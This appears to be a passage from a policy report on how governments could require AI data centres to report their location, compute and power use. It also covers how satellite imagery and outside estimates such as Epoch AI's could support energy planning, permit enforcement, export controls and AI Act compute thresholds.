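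In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require owners of large AI clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The initial threshold was a theoretical peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in one data centre with a fast internal network. Reaching it takes about 50,000 H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers, or about 100,000 working with 16-bit numbers. The department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but never completed them, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

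Epoch AI now publishes estimates of much of what the order would have required owners to report to the government in confidence. Abilene's first two buildings, at 5.04 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, would have been well above the threshold in March 2026. But these estimates cannot fully replace the reporting duty, because owners know exactly how many chips they have and would have had to report sites that no tracker had found.

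The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects electricity sales from utilities by broad groups of customers, such as homes and commercial businesses, so its figures do not show how much a particular data centre uses. In early 2024 the agency used an emergency procedure to try to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, a federal court temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The case shows that a reporting duty can fail in court if an agency rushes the procedure. In 2026 the EIA began pilot surveys of data centres in a few regions.

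US states set their own reporting rules. A 2025 Texas law requires new electricity customers of at least 75 MW to tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar connection elsewhere that could lead them to change or drop the request. This should make it easier to spot duplicate requests for the same project. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have required data centres to report their water use, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements on the industry. A law on advanced AI that he signed the month before covers developers' safety practices and incidents, but not the location of their chips.

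| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | Data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power | Energy, water, IT power and floor area | Authorities; the public sees totals |
| US cluster reporting (revoked in 2025) | Owners of clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Location and computing power | The US government |
| Texas law of 2025 | New customers of at least 75 MW | Similar connection requests and backup generators | The utility |
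| California AI law of 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Safety practices and serious incidents | The state; the public sees some documents |

None of these rules provides a public list of AI data centres with their owners, chips and electricity use. Yglesias notes many new laws meant to curb data centre development, yet he could not find out whether construction was speeding up. Even a simple register of addresses, owners, capacities and opening dates would show whether it was.

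Policymakers would first have to define which sites a register covers. Scher and Thiergart warn that if countries had to declare every data centre above, say, 5 MW, the list would include sites that run classified government networks. Most of the listed sites would have no AI chips. Basing the duty to declare on the number of AI chips would avoid much of that problem.

Officials would also need a way to check the reports. Satellite images could reveal unreported sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that information from data-centre suppliers could help too, because these buildings need many specialised components besides chips. An owner hiding a site would then have to keep its suppliers quiet as well.

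Mandatory reports could improve the outside estimates. Epoch AI tuned its cooling model on some of the same cases it used to judge the model's accuracy. A regulator could ask trackers to estimate the capacity of a random sample of sites, then compare the results with the owners' confidential reports. It could publish the overall error without revealing any company's figures.

### Official use so far

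There are few documented cases of officials using outside tracking data on AI data centres. Such data has most clearly influenced permit disputes. The Federation says the aerial photographs of Colossus 1 prompted a public outcry in Memphis, but the health department's decisions depended on whether the law required a permit. In New Jersey, the state fined DataOne over generators that journalists had filmed with a thermal drone, but it is unclear how much the footage influenced the decision.

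There appears to be no public case of a court, legislature or regulator basing a decision on a tracker's estimate of a site's compute. Epoch AI does paid work for governments, and some officials probably read its database, but this doesn't show that the data changed a policy. The case for using these estimates therefore rests mainly on their potential benefits.

### Energy planning

A utility usually knows how much power a customer has requested, so a satellite estimate rarely improves on the utility's figures. At Epoch AI's stated accuracy, a 500 MW estimate has a likely range of about 360 to 700 MW, which is too wide for designing a power line. Outside evidence is more useful to neighbouring utilities, legislators and residents, who may not be able to see the request.

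Images can also help separate active projects from speculative ones. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres. Yglesias quotes Shawn Regan, who wrote the article containing the Manhattan Institute's chart, as saying the audit is meant to help identify projects with "real development potential". Auditors could use images to check which projects have cleared land or laid foundations. They would also need evidence of financing and equipment orders, because a project on bare ground might not be speculative, only not yet under construction.

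For regional planning, researchers can combine outside evidence with official statistics. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) identifies sites from company disclosures, energy databases, images and policy documents, then uses official figures on generating capacity to calculate a "Power Stress Index" for each region. Its free Landsat and Sentinel images provide geographical context but are too coarse to count cooling units. If the EIA published reliable electricity figures for data centres, studies like this could replace some of their assumptions with measurements.

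### Permit enforcement

Outside monitoring is best suited to enforcing permits, because many permits limit things that a camera can see. An inspector can count the turbines in an image and compare the total with the number in the permit, without estimating compute. The image may still leave a legal question unresolved, as in the dispute over xAI's "temporary" turbines.

Pollution measurements can add evidence that the equipment is running. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures pollution over the contiguous United States hourly during daylight. The study concludes that satellites can help assess whether data centres comply with emissions rules. It notes that some large AI sites in effect run private power plants, possibly with little public oversight of their emissions.

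Each TEMPO measurement covers an area of about 2 by 4.5 km, so it cannot show which turbine produced the emissions. An agency that saw unusually high emissions would still need data from monitors on the exhaust stacks, which it could require as a condition of the permit.

### Export controls

Satellite images can help officials check whether a chip shipment's stated destination is plausible. The Federation notes that the US Commerce Department decided in November 2025 to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. An image of Khazna's Ajman site taken on 13 November showed significant progress on its roof. If an exporter had named Ajman as the destination that month, an official would have had good reason to ask where the chips would be stored until the building was ready.

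Ajman's planned capacity of 100 MW also limits how many chips it can use. Nvidia's newer chips at Colossus 2 need about 2.15 kW each, including their share of the power for other IT equipment, so Ajman could run at most about 46,000 of them. A request to send 100,000 to the site would need an explanation.

Even when a destination is plausible, the exporting government would need serial numbers, delivery records and inspections to check that the chips arrived and stayed there. It would also need the owner's customer records to find out who was renting the chips.

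### Safety rules

Most safety rules apply to a model or its developer, so outside estimates of data centres help only indirectly. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer knows how much compute it used, but an outsider would have to guess which sites were used, how long they ran and how much of their capacity went to that model.

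Outside estimates can still show which companies could train such a model. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, could reach the threshold in about three days. If a company controlled a site that size and had never sent a notification, the Commission could ask how it was using the chips. The company might have a good explanation, such as renting them to customers or using them only to run finished models, but the Commission would need contracts or computing records to check it.
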